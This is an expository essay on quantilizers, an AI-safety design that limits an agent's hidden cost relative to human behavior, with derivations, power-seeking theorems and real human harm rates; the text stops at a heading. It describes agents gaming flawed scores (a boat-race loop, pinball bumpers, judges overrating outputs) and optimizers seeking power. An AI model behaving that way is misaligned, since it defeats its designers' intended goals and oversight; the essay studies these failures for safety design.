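# Whether ordinary human behavior is safe enough to anchor a quantilizer's cost bound

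## Quantilizers and the limit on expected cost

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that pursues a goal, but not as hard as it can. An ordinary optimizing agent scores its available actions and takes the best one. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designers already trust, usually the distribution of what people would do in the same situation. It keeps the best-scoring fraction of that distribution, say the top 1%, and picks an action from it at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2015. Her paper *Quantilizers* was published in 2016 in the papers of the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference.

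A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of actions causes, on average, at most 100 times as much harm as the people whose behavior it starts from, even if its score leaves that harm out. This guarantee makes the design attractive, but its value depends on how harmful ordinary human conduct is. A hundredfold increase may be acceptable if people cause almost no harm, but may not be if the starting point is the harm they do when they drive, trade shares or prescribe drugs.

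### Why maximizing an incomplete score goes wrong

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy. Neth gives human examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Schools care about education but measure test scores, and a university department cares about good research but counts publications. At first, the publication count and the research improve together. But time is limited, and a department that pursues only the count ends up publishing many variations on one paper.

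Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this pattern into a theorem in 2020, and Neth examines how much it shows. In the theorem, the world is described by a list of features that each use some of a limited supply of resources, and the score depends on only some of those features. Maximizing the score drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because as long as an omitted feature is above that value, the optimizer can move resources from it to a feature that counts toward the score.

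Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The true value is highest when both features are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if the agent started from (3, 3), but raises it slightly, from 4, if it started from (2, 2). Maximizing an incomplete score can therefore be better or worse than doing nothing. Neth argues that it is worse when some omitted feature matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for reducing it to its minimum. That condition plausibly holds for most of the things people worry about losing, though the theorem describes only where optimization ends up, not how soon it gets there.

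*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several cruder examples from machines. In a boat-racing game, a learning agent maximized its points by circling forever through one speed boost instead of finishing the race. Evolved walkers that were supposed to move fast grew very long legs and fell over.

In all these cases, the score was a decent guide to ordinary behavior but a terrible one to the strange behavior that scored highest. The same thing happens with language models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers an automated judge that replaces expert ratings during training. Such a judge can match the experts' ratings on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones, and a sample of typical outputs will not reveal the error. On a clinical note-writing task, correcting the judge with the model's current outputs did not fix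 the problem.

Neth suggests that stand-ins may be acceptable if nobody optimizes them too hard. One remedy Neth discusses is to stop optimizing as soon as things get worse, but somebody has to notice the change, which is difficult when the damage is slow or hard to measure. Taylor's design does not depend on anyone noticing, because it fixes in advance how far the agent may move from a distribution that people already trust.

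### The sampling rule

The design has four ingredients. The base distribution $\gamma$ assigns a probability $\gamma(a)$ to each action $a$, here the probability that a human would take it. The proxy utility $U(a)$ is the score the designers wrote down, or the expected score if the action's results are uncertain. The hidden cost $c(a)$ is the harm that $U$ does not count, so the action's true value is $U(a) - c(a)$. Nobody knows $c$; if the designers did, they would have included it in the score. The number $q$, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the base distribution the agent keeps.

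Given these, the agent sorts all actions from the highest $U$ to the lowest. It goes down the list, adding up the probabilities $\gamma(a)$, until the total reaches $q$. It discards everything below that point and draws one action from what remains, in proportion to $\gamma$. Each action in the kept part thus has probability

$$Q(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

and every discarded action has probability zero. If the last action on the kept side straddles the boundary, it gets only the probability that is left over.

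The top fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions. If people take the highest-scoring action 4% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes it 40% of the time. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates people. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, the agent approaches an optimizer that can choose only among actions people have some chance of taking.

An "action" here can mean one keystroke, a whole business plan or a rule for behaving over a year, and the choice of meaning matters a good deal once an agent makes many decisions in a row.

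*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, uses as its main example an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. A pure maximizer ignores whether it crashes the market in the process. A quantilizer based on human trading picks from the more profitable things that traders do, and traders seldom crash the market. It might make less money than the maximizer but more than the average trader.

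The announcement places the design in a longer tradition of "satisficing", which means settling for any action that scores above some threshold. A well-known flaw of satisficing is that building a ruthless maximizer and giving it the task is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer is protected from this flaw only because humans rarely take that action, which gives it a low probability under $\gamma$. If people would do this once in a billion cases, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do it at most once in ten million.

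### Deriving the bound

The derivation takes two steps. First, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This follows directly from the sampling rule, because a kept action has probability $\gamma(a)/q$, a discarded one has zero, and the one at the boundary has something in between:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

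Second, multiply both sides by the hidden cost $c(a)$ and add up over all actions. On the left this gives the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. On the right it gives the expected hidden cost of one ordinary human action, which is the base cost $k$, divided by $q$:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

The multiplication is valid only if $c(a)$ is never negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The proof needs no other assumption about $c$ and none about $U$, so the inequality holds whether the score is excellent or worthless. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q = 0.01$.

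A small case shows what the bound does and does not pin down. Take 1,000 actions that people are equally likely to choose. One of them has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the others have none, so the base cost is $k = 1$. With $q = 0.01$ the agent keeps the ten best-scoring actions and takes each with probability one in ten. If the harmful action is among the ten, the expected cost is 1,000 divided by 10, or 100, exactly the limit $k/q$. If it is not among them, the expected cost is zero. Other values of $q$ work the same way:

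| $q$ | Actions kept | Expected cost if the harmful action is kept | Expected cost if it is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | (cannot happen) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

In general, if the kept actions carry a share $s$ of the base cost, quantilizing multiplies the expected cost by $s/q$. This factor can range from 0 to $1/q$. If the score were unrelated to harm, the bad action would land in the top ten one time in a hundred, and the factor would average 1, no worse than imitation. The full factor of 100 appears only when the kept actions carry all of the harm. Taylor's bound covers that worst case because nobody can rule it out without knowing something about $c$.

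The bound is simpler for catastrophes. Let $c(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ causes one specific disaster. The base cost is then the catastrophe probability $p$, the chance that a single human action causes the disaster, and the quantilizer's chance of causing it is at most $p/q$. If people cause the disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes it at most once in ten thousand. The bound gives no information once $q$ is as small as $p$, because $p/q$ is then 1 and no probability can exceed 1. For example, if one human action in a thousand is disastrous and the quantilizer keeps only the top thousandth, every action it keeps could be disastrous.

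### Why no other agent does better under the same limit

An agent could respect the limit trivially, by imitating people and ignoring the proxy utility. Taylor showed that the $q$-quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy utility of any agent whose expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times the base cost for every non-negative cost function.

Suppose an agent picks action $a$ with probability $P(a)$ and respects the limit for every cost function. Then it must respect the limit for the cost function that assigns $1/\gamma(a^*)$ to one action $a^*$ and zero to every other action. The expected cost under the base distribution $\gamma$ is then exactly 1. The agent's expected cost is $P(a^*)/\gamma(a^*)$, which the limit requires to be at most $1/q$, so $P(a^*) \le \gamma(a^*)/q$. Since $a^*$ could be any action, this bound holds for every action.

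Within these ceilings, proxy utility is highest when the best-scoring action gets as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when the actions used have a total base probability of $q$, which is the quantilizer's rule. In the example with 1,000 actions and $q = 0.01$, the ceiling is one tenth for each action, so proxy utility is highest when each of the top ten actions has a probability of one tenth.

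The argument also explains why some natural alternatives fail. If an agent gives any probability to an action people would never take, its expected hidden cost has no limit, because the harm of that action adds nothing to the base cost, however large it is. Carey points out that this problem applies to many methods that blend imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. Such a method settles on one action, and when the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under $\gamma$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

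The quantilizer is optimal only in the sense that it is the best agent for designers who know nothing about where the hidden costs lie and want protection against the worst arrangement of them. Designers who knew that a particular action was dangerous could forbid it and do better. The optimality result also takes $q$ as given.

As Carey restates Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy utility minus $k/q$. This guaranteed minimum depends heavily on the base cost $k$. In an invented example, imitating people earns an expected proxy utility of 50, and quantilizing at $q = 0.01$ raises it to 90. If the people imitated have a base cost of 0.1, quantilizing raises the guaranteed minimum from 49.9 to 80. If their base cost is 1, the same quantilizer lowers it from 49 to −10.

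Carey also tried the design on three simple control tasks, each with a faulty score. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was scored on how far it leaned. In another, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was. The third was a pinball game in which players could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the intended goals.

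The results were weaker against plain imitation. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theorem applied, because its hidden cost was never negative. These are toy problems, and they support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximizing much more strongly than the claim that it is more useful than copying people.

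Part of the gap comes from how Carey had to build the agents. The theorem concerns the human distribution itself, but the agents had only an imperfect imitation of it, learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per task. To judge the safety of human behavior separately from these sampling and imitation errors, we can assume that the quantilizer draws from exactly the distribution of actions that people would take.

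### The argument for safety

With the bound in hand, the case for trusting a quantilizer built on human behavior has three premises:

1. The base cost of human actions is small.
2. Hidden costs are never negative.
3. The base cost multiplied by $1/q$ is tolerable.

Therefore the quantilizer is safe enough.

The argument is valid for a single decision, but the second and third premises each raise a difficulty. Human actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs, and a quantilizer might lose the benefits while keeping the costs. Whoever is responsible for the agent has to judge what cost is tolerable, and an agent that acts a million times needs a far smaller cost per action than one that acts once. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

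The first premise concerns human conduct, and Taylor's theorem does not support it. The theorem only limits how large a quantilizer's expected cost can be relative to that of the base distribution $\gamma$. The proof would be the same if $\gamma$ described the working habits of burglars. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would then cause at most 100 times the expected hidden harm of a burglar's action, but this bound would not show that the quantilizer was safe. Later mathematical work also assumes, rather than proves, that the base cost is small. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the method to decisions that unfold over many steps, starts by assuming an unknown non-negative cost whose expected value under the reference distribution is at most 1.

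Carey explains the appeal of this assumption by comparing it to teaching, where a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly. Someone who asks an agent to make money and forgets to add "without fraud" probably belongs to a population that mostly earns money without fraud, so the population's behavior still reflects the missing rule. This seems right, and it explains why human conduct is a better starting point than, say, a uniform choice among all possible actions. But when the multiplier is 100 or 1,000, people can break a rule rarely enough to count as decent by any everyday standard and still break it too often for a quantilizer to be safe.

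The first and third premises together imply that the base cost is small enough only if it is at most $q$ times the tolerance. Suppose those responsible will accept a one-in-a-million chance of a given catastrophe per action, and want the agent to work at the level of the top 1% of human actions. The bound guarantees that level of risk only if people ordinarily cause the catastrophe at most once in a hundred million actions. For the top 0.1%, the limit is once in a billion.

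## Which people and which actions make up ordinary human behavior

The expected harm of ordinary human behavior depends on who is acting, in what circumstances and with what tools, and on how much behavior counts as one action. MIRI warned in its announcement that a quantilizer's results depend strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution. One of its examples is an AI system tasked with curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base distribution gives such an action very low probability, so the risk depends heavily on whose behavior that distribution describes.

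Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference-class problem. A 50-year-old pharmacist who works nights belongs to the class of pharmacists, the class of night workers and the class of 50-year-olds. Each class has its own rate of serious mistakes, and an insurer cannot tell from the figures which rate to apply to this pharmacist. A quantilizer's designers, however, can choose the class, because the one they pick becomes the distribution that the agent draws from. They can pick a careful class, but then they need the rate of harm for that class and cannot substitute a convenient rate from another group.

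### Why not treat all options alike

Designers could avoid choosing among people by giving every option the same probability. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a discouraging theorem about quantilizers with this uniform base. For agents that choose among final outcomes, the theorem compares how many ways of scoring the outcomes lead the agent to one group of outcomes with how many lead it to another.

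Their running example is a version of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills him immediately, he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A maximizer survives in four of the six because two of the three endings require survival. A quantilizer with a uniform base and $q$ at or below one third behaves the same way, since it keeps only the top ending. With $q = 2/3$, it picks evenly between the best two endings. It then survives for certain in two of the six cases and half the time in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

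The general theorem compares a small group of outcomes with a larger one that contains $n$ copies of it, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the small group into each copy. For every rearrangement of the scores that makes the smaller group more likely, at least $n$ make the larger group more likely. Turner and Tadepalli interpret this as a tendency to seek power. An agent that stays switched on and keeps its options open can reach many more outcomes than one that does not, so most outcomes are available only to an agent that has first gained some power.

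For quantilizers, the theorem assumes a uniform base. The proof works by swapping the scores of two outcomes and checking that their probabilities swap too, which fails if one outcome was far more probable to begin with, as can happen with a human base. In an invented example with three outcomes, people choose a modest one 98% of the time and each of two power grabs 1% of the time. With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer using this base chooses the modest outcome with at least 80% probability, whatever the scores. With a uniform base and the same $q$, it would grab power in four of the six possible score rankings.

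This protection disappears if $q$ is small enough. With $q = 0.01$, the agent that starts from human behavior also grabs power in four of the six orders, because a single power grab fills the whole top 1%. So although the theorem does not apply to a human base, the safety of that base still depends on how rare power-seeking is among the people sampled, compared with $q$.

Seeking global power does seem to be rare. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that nearly everyone wants money, that many fewer people would rob a bank to get it, and that "precious few pursue global power". Thorstad uses this to argue that theorems like Turner and Tadepalli's do not show that machines would seek power to a catastrophic degree, because an agent can find power useful and still refuse to do what getting it requires. The same observation supports using human behavior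 as the quantilizer's base distribution, but only loosely, since "precious few" could mean one person in a million or one in a billion. With $q = 0.001$, the bound on the probability that the quantilizer pursues global power is one in a thousand in the first case and one in a million in the second.

### Whose actions

An obvious improvement on a random member of the public is a good one. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, proposes to define the base distribution for a task as

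$$\gamma_{\text{task}}(a) = P(a \mid \text{a good human attempts the task}).$$

Jermyn would get this distribution from a language model trained to continue text written by people. The designers would give the model an opening line about a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and the model would continue with that person's description of how they plan to do it.

This could go wrong even if the model samples perfectly. Jermyn points out that it might draw someone who is not so good but thinks of themselves as good, and who therefore still fits the description. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would use the task to do serious harm, and that nine in ten of these people would not claim to be good (both figures are invented). The description then excludes most of them, leaving about one harmful person in 10,000. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could still act like one of them up to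 1% of the time.

Jermyn also expects that asking for a more capable person would raise the odds of a bad outcome. A random good person will not solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, so the designers might ask for someone who is "good and extremely capable". The model might then play a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn notes that this problem arises whenever people gain new capabilities, whether or not AI is involved.

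The argument behind the quantilizer's bound also limits how much harm a description like this can add. If the description fits a share $r$ of the population, restricting the base to those people makes no action more than $1/r$ times as likely as before, so the base cost rises by a factor of at most $1/r$. If "good" fits nine people in ten, asking for a good person can raise the base cost by at most about 11%. If "extremely capable" fits one person in 1,000, asking for such a person could raise it by a factor of 1,000. Quantilizing at $q = 0.01$ could then multiply it by another 100, for a total factor of 100,000.

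That is a worst case, and for many harms, choosing capable people actually lowers the risk. Trained pharmacists surely make fewer dosing errors than the public would. Still, designers who know only that the public is fairly harmless know very little about its top thousandth.

Training also changes which harms are likely. A random adult in charge of a hospital's drug orders would probably poison someone within days, but would have little idea how to steal opioids unnoticed. A trained pharmacist is much less likely to get a dose wrong, but much more able to steal drugs. So there may be no population that is safest for every kind of harm.

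Designers can respond by trusting people in a more limited way. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a method closely related to quantilizing, in which an agent is penalized for straying from the behavior of trusted people, who could be randomly sampled humans. The paper assumes only that these people will avoid the "particular bad outcomes" that the designers want to prevent.

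For a quantilizer, this means relying on the $p/q$ limit for one specific disaster. If that disaster is the overthrow of human control over the world, a random adult is probably a very safe choice. But the guarantee then covers only that disaster, so an agent could satisfy it while handling drug orders as badly as a random adult would, or up to $1/q$ times worse.

At the other extreme, designers could sample the actions of one employee whose work they know well, or even their own. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, gives a reason to choose people this familiar. Any strategy needs some assumption about the score, because a sufficiently misleading score could defeat it. Carey assumes that designers may forget some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

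A score is much more likely to cover people's common mistakes when the people who write it also supply the behavior. Software engineers who write a score for drug orders have probably never confused two drugs with similar names, so they could easily leave that mistake out of the score, even though pharmacists make it regularly. Having pharmacists write the score would help, as would asking them which of their common mistakes it misses.

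### The situation and the powers that come with it

The same pharmacist can do more harm in one workplace than in another. Suppose a nurse checks each order before the drug reaches the patient and catches most of the dangerous ones. If an agent copied the pharmacist's orders perfectly but sent them straight to an automatic pump, its actions would have the same probabilities as the pharmacist's but a higher hidden cost. A base cost measured with the nurse in place would no longer apply.

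An agent's powers also matter, since people refrain from some actions only because they are unable to do them. Thorstad says that people don't seek global power partly because they expect to fail and partly because most find world domination unappealing. Thorstad would also not rob a bank even if escape were certain, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law, but admits to sometimes bending these scruples.

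Someone who gains new powers will probably keep most of the restraint that comes from their values but lose most of the restraint that comes from expecting to fail. Bank robbery is rare among people who would almost certainly get caught, so its rarity is weak evidence of what the same people would do with undetectable access to the bank's transfer system.

The relevant base distribution is what people would do in the agent's position, with the agent's powers. We have good records for some positions because people already hold them. But nobody has been able to read and act on every patient file in a country overnight. We would have to guess what people would do with that ability, which gives us a much weaker basis than records do.

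### Where the variety comes from

A quantilizer needs a range of actions to choose from, and one person in one situation may not provide that range. In an online discussion of quantilizers, a commenter raised the possibility that machine learning could become so good at predicting people that it might predict one particular action with near certainty. If the predictions were less good, any variety in them would come more from the algorithm's flaws than from the person.

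Perfect sampling makes this objection stronger, because there are no prediction errors to add variety. Suppose a pharmacist with a given patient's chart has a 99.99% chance of ordering 5 milligrams of a certain drug and a 0.01% chance of doing anything else. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can then choose something else at most 1% of the time, however high the alternatives score. This makes it about as safe as the pharmacist's usual order, but hardly more useful than plain imitation.

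A participant in the same discussion replied that a person could have taken many different plans. Often someone fails to take a plan because it never came to mind, rather than because they judged it bad. A predictor could therefore vary the person's starting state slightly and collect the different actions that result. For example, it could simulate the person with the options reordered or presented differently, feeling slightly warmer or colder, or having just thought of a random word or sentence. The participant conceded that all these methods have problems in the worst case, but considered them fine in most cases, especially if designers choose a different method for each kind of task.

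These variations have different effects on safety:

- **Reordering the options** leaves the person's knowledge and values alone, which makes it probably the mildest. Its main danger is slips. If a pharmacist picks drugs from a list, a new order puts different drugs next to each other and changes which wrong one is easy to click.
- **Changing the temperature** is harmless when the temperature has nothing to do with the decision. The reply gave the example of deciding whether to wear a jacket, where it plainly makes the decision worse. The person is then acting sensibly on false information.
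- **Adding random thoughts** produces the most variety, and it can also suggest harmful plans that the person would never otherwise have considered.

A small share of bad starting states can account for most of the base cost. Suppose the pharmacist normally makes a fatal error in one order per million, but one variation in 100 impairs the pharmacist's judgment and raises the rate to one in 1,000. The average rate is then about 11 per million. With $q = 0.01$, the bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900. Designers would therefore have to check the variations as carefully as the people.

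A predictor with less information also produces a more varied distribution. If its input does not identify the pharmacist on duty, the distribution covers everyone on the staff, including the least careful. Leaving out information about the patient could be much more dangerous. Pharmacists order insulin for some patients and not for others, and nearly all of these orders are correct for the patients they were written for. But an agent that draws from all of them without using the patient's chart will sometimes give insulin to someone who does not need it, which can kill. The harm comes from separating the action from its situation, so designers who want more variety should not get it by hiding facts that the person relied on.

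### How much behavior counts as one action

Turner and Tadepalli remark that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Random turns soon run the car off the road, while reaching a random destination requires competent driving all the way. The size of an action matters in the same way when a quantilizer's base distribution is human behavior.

Almost every keystroke looks harmless on its own. Its cost depends on what comes before and after it, since typing "g" instead of "mg" turns an order for 5 milligrams into one for 5 grams. Most people do some serious harm to someone over a whole career. The base cost therefore rises with the size of the action, while the multiplier $1/q$ stays the same.

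An invented hospital shows how far apart the results can be. Its agent approves drug orders, and its score counts speed and price but leaves out serious injuries to patients. The designers might sample the hospital's experienced pharmacists, who cause one serious injury per million orders. Or they might sample everyone who can approve orders, including trainees and temporary staff, who together cause one per 100,000. An action could be one order or a whole shift of 200 orders. With $q = 0.01$ the bound is 100 times the base probability:

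| People sampled | One action is | Chance of a serious injury per action | Highest chance after quantilizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced pharmacists | one order | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Experienced pharmacists | one shift | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| All approving staff | one order | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All approving staff | one shift | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 |

The choice of people makes a real tenfold difference, but much of the difference between an order and a shift is only a matter of units. At 200 orders per shift, an agent that quantilizes each order separately and causes an injury in one order per 10,000 will cause about one injury every 50 shifts. That is the same limit as for an agent that quantilizes whole shifts. Counting by order does not make the agent 200 times safer, so the designers should compare both figures with what they would accept over the same period.

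The two limits agree only if each order causes harm independently of the others. They can differ when the harm comes from a combination, such as two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. A person planning a whole shift would see both orders, so the pair would be rare in the base distribution over shifts. An agent that quantilizes one order at a time can make each of the two orders more likely.

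Larger actions have a different drawback, because each one is more likely to include a serious injury. A pharmacist who works 220 shifts a year for 40 years approves about 1.76 million orders. At the experienced pharmacists' rate, about 83% of such careers include at least one serious injury. If the agent chose among whole careers, the bound would allow a serious injury to be certain for any $q$ below 0.83.

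## Everyday harm from accidents, errors and crime

The hospital example used invented injury rates, but governments, regulators and engineers have measured real rates for several common kinds of harm. Their figures cover the part of the human base cost that comes from accidents, errors and crimes that happen somewhere every day. Wars and other rare disasters need different methods, because a few events account for most of the deaths.

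Published rates seldom come per action, so designers have to convert them. If people cause a harm $r$ times per mile, shift or year, and take $n$ actions in that time, the base probability for one action is

$$p = \frac{r}{n}.$$

Statisticians supply $r$, and the designers set $n$ by deciding what counts as an action. Many published rates are average counts, such as deaths per mile, and one crash can kill several people. Treating such a count as a probability only slightly overstates the risk, because the chance of at least one death can never exceed the average number of deaths.

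### Deaths on the road

Driving has unusually good figures because some governments estimate the distance people drive as well as counting the deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* projects 36,640 deaths in US traffic crashes that year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The agency's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, but first quarters tend to fall below the yearly average, so 1.10 is the better figure to use.

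That is one death per 91 million miles. If one action is a mile of driving, $p$ is 1 in 91 million. If one action is a single decision, and a driver makes ten per mile, $p$ is 1 in 910 million. If one action is a year of driving, at 12,000 miles a year, $p$ is about 1 in 7,600.

The count excludes injuries and near misses, and it includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. A drunk driver who dies after hitting a tree counts the same as a pedestrian killed by a drunk driver.

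A US figure may also be a poor guide to driving elsewhere. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths worldwide at 1.16 million in 2025, but WHO gives no rate per mile. Official records in many countries are also incomplete. In the national figures compiled in World Road Statistics' *The Uneven Road to Zero*, North America has the highest death rate of any region, at 11.43 per 100,000 people, so Africa's official rate is lower than that. WHO estimates Africa's rate at 18.8. The two sets of figures come from different years, but the gap suggests that official records in Africa miss more than a third of the deaths.

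Road death rates depend partly on roads and vehicles, not just on how people drive. WHO recommends designing both on the assumption that people will always make mistakes, so that the resulting crashes are survivable. The global death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, and more careful driving is unlikely to explain all of that drop. An agent that drove exactly like a person would have the same low death rate only if its roads and vehicles made mistakes equally survivable.

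### Homicide

The worldwide homicide rate was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. Regional rates range from 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia to 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Designers who sampled people from one of these regions instead of the other would change the base rate of homicide by a factor of 21.

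The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects these homicide figures from national authorities, which take them from police or death certificates. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) defines the crime as an unlawful killing by someone who intended to kill or seriously injure the victim. Many countries report only in some years, and UNODC estimates the missing rates. If a country has reported only once since 2000, UNODC applies that one rate to every year. If a country has never reported, UNODC uses its region's average.

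Homicide is one of the best-recorded crimes because, as UNODC notes, police are more likely to learn of a killing than of other offences. The homicide count excludes assaults that the victim survived and deaths in armed conflict, which the UN tracks separately.

UNODC counts victims, while a quantilizer's designers care about killers, but the average number of killings per person is the same either way. If there are 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, then there are 5.1 killings per 100,000 people, however many killers were responsible.

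Converting to a rate per action requires a bold assumption, because nobody knows how many actions a person takes in a year. If people are awake for 16 hours a day and each waking minute counts as one action, a person takes 350,400 actions a year, and the homicide rate is about 1 in 6.9 billion per action.

### Errors in routine tasks

Engineers who assess nuclear plants estimate how often an operator will close the wrong valve or skip a step. Their field, human reliability analysis, assigns each task a "human error probability", which is already a rate per action.

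*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes the two best-known techniques. One is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up a standard error probability for each one, and adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and for the way one mistake makes the next more likely. The analyst then draws a tree of everything that could happen and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure.

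The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine types, each with a standard error probability, and then picks from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition $i$ has a maximum multiplier $m_i$, and the analyst judges what proportion $a_i$ of its full effect applies:

$$p = p_{\text{type}} \times \prod_i \left[(m_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right].$$

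In one worked example, an operator has to return a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The standard error probability for this type of task is 0.003, or about 1 in 330. But the operator is somewhat inexperienced, has to use a technique opposite to the usual one, and underestimates the danger. These conditions multiply the probability by 1.8, 6 and 3.4, raising it to 0.11, or 1 in 9.

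Much of this depends on the analyst's judgment, so validation studies matter. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews several. In the most encouraging one, Kirwan gave 30 tasks to 30 experienced analysts. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. For nearly all the tasks, the true error rates came from real plants or simulators, and the analysts did not know them. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, and no method clearly did better than the others. The analysts were poor at telling which of their own estimates were accurate.

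An earlier European exercise had much worse results. Even after the organizers removed differences in how teams broke down the task, many estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Teams that worked in the most detail tended to overlook the most important errors.

Smaller studies had results closer to Kirwan's. Maguire used HEART to predict aircrew errors in tasks such as landing and hovering, and the predictions were within a factor of ten of rates from US Army records. In an experiment by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory, and the probability that they failed to shut a machine down in time was 0.029. The THERP estimate was 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the adjustment. Boring and colleagues doubt that all these failures were errors, because participants had some incentive to keep the machine running to finish more parts.

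So these probabilities can be used as rough estimates for routine work. They are less well supported for diagnosis, where an operator has to work out what has gone wrong, because Kirwan's tasks did not include it. SPAR-H, a simplified method that Bell and Holroyd also describe, starts from an error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis. But its developers calibrated those figures against other methods, so they add little independent evidence.

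An error probability also covers more events than a death rate. It includes slips that a colleague catches a second later, whereas road statistics leave out near misses. To get a rate of harm, designers must multiply the error probability by the share of errors that hurt someone. If that share were one in 1,000 (an invented figure), the standard HEART task would injure someone about once in 330,000 attempts.

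### Misconduct at work

Insider fraud is the everyday crime closest to what designers fear from an AI agent, since the culprit already has legitimate access. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, part of the best-known series on such fraud, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. It doesn't count the employees who could have committed fraud and did not, so a fraud rate can't be calculated from it alone.

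Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they have a denominator but are unclear about what they count. Credit Connect's *One in eight workers admit to selling company logins* (2026) reports a survey by Cifas, a fraud prevention service, in which 13% of employees said that in the past year they had sold their login details to a former colleague *or knew someone who had*. The headline leaves out those who only knew a seller. If each respondent would have heard about a sale by any of 50 colleagues, the 13% could arise with only about 0.3% of employees selling their logins.

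US financial advisers have better data, because they must register with an industry regulator and disclose complaints and disciplinary action. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers every registered adviser from 2005 to 2015, about 8 million adviser-years. It counts only six of the regulator's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement. In a given year, 0.60% of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure.

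That rate undercounts misconduct because it omits clients who never noticed the loss or never complained, and misconduct appears to be most common where clients know least about finance. It may also overcount, since some firms may settle weak complaints to be rid of them. Much of the misconduct is less serious than theft. A quarter of the disputes involved unsuitable investments, and only about 7% of the allegations concerned fraud.

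If an adviser makes 20 decisions for clients on each of 250 working days, or 5,000 a year, the misconduct rate is 1 in 830,000 per decision. But this counts each disclosure as one bad decision, which surely understates the rate, since the typical fraud in the ACFE report went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. If each case of adviser misconduct involved 100 bad decisions, the rate would be 1 in 8,300.

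### What the rates allow at different values of q

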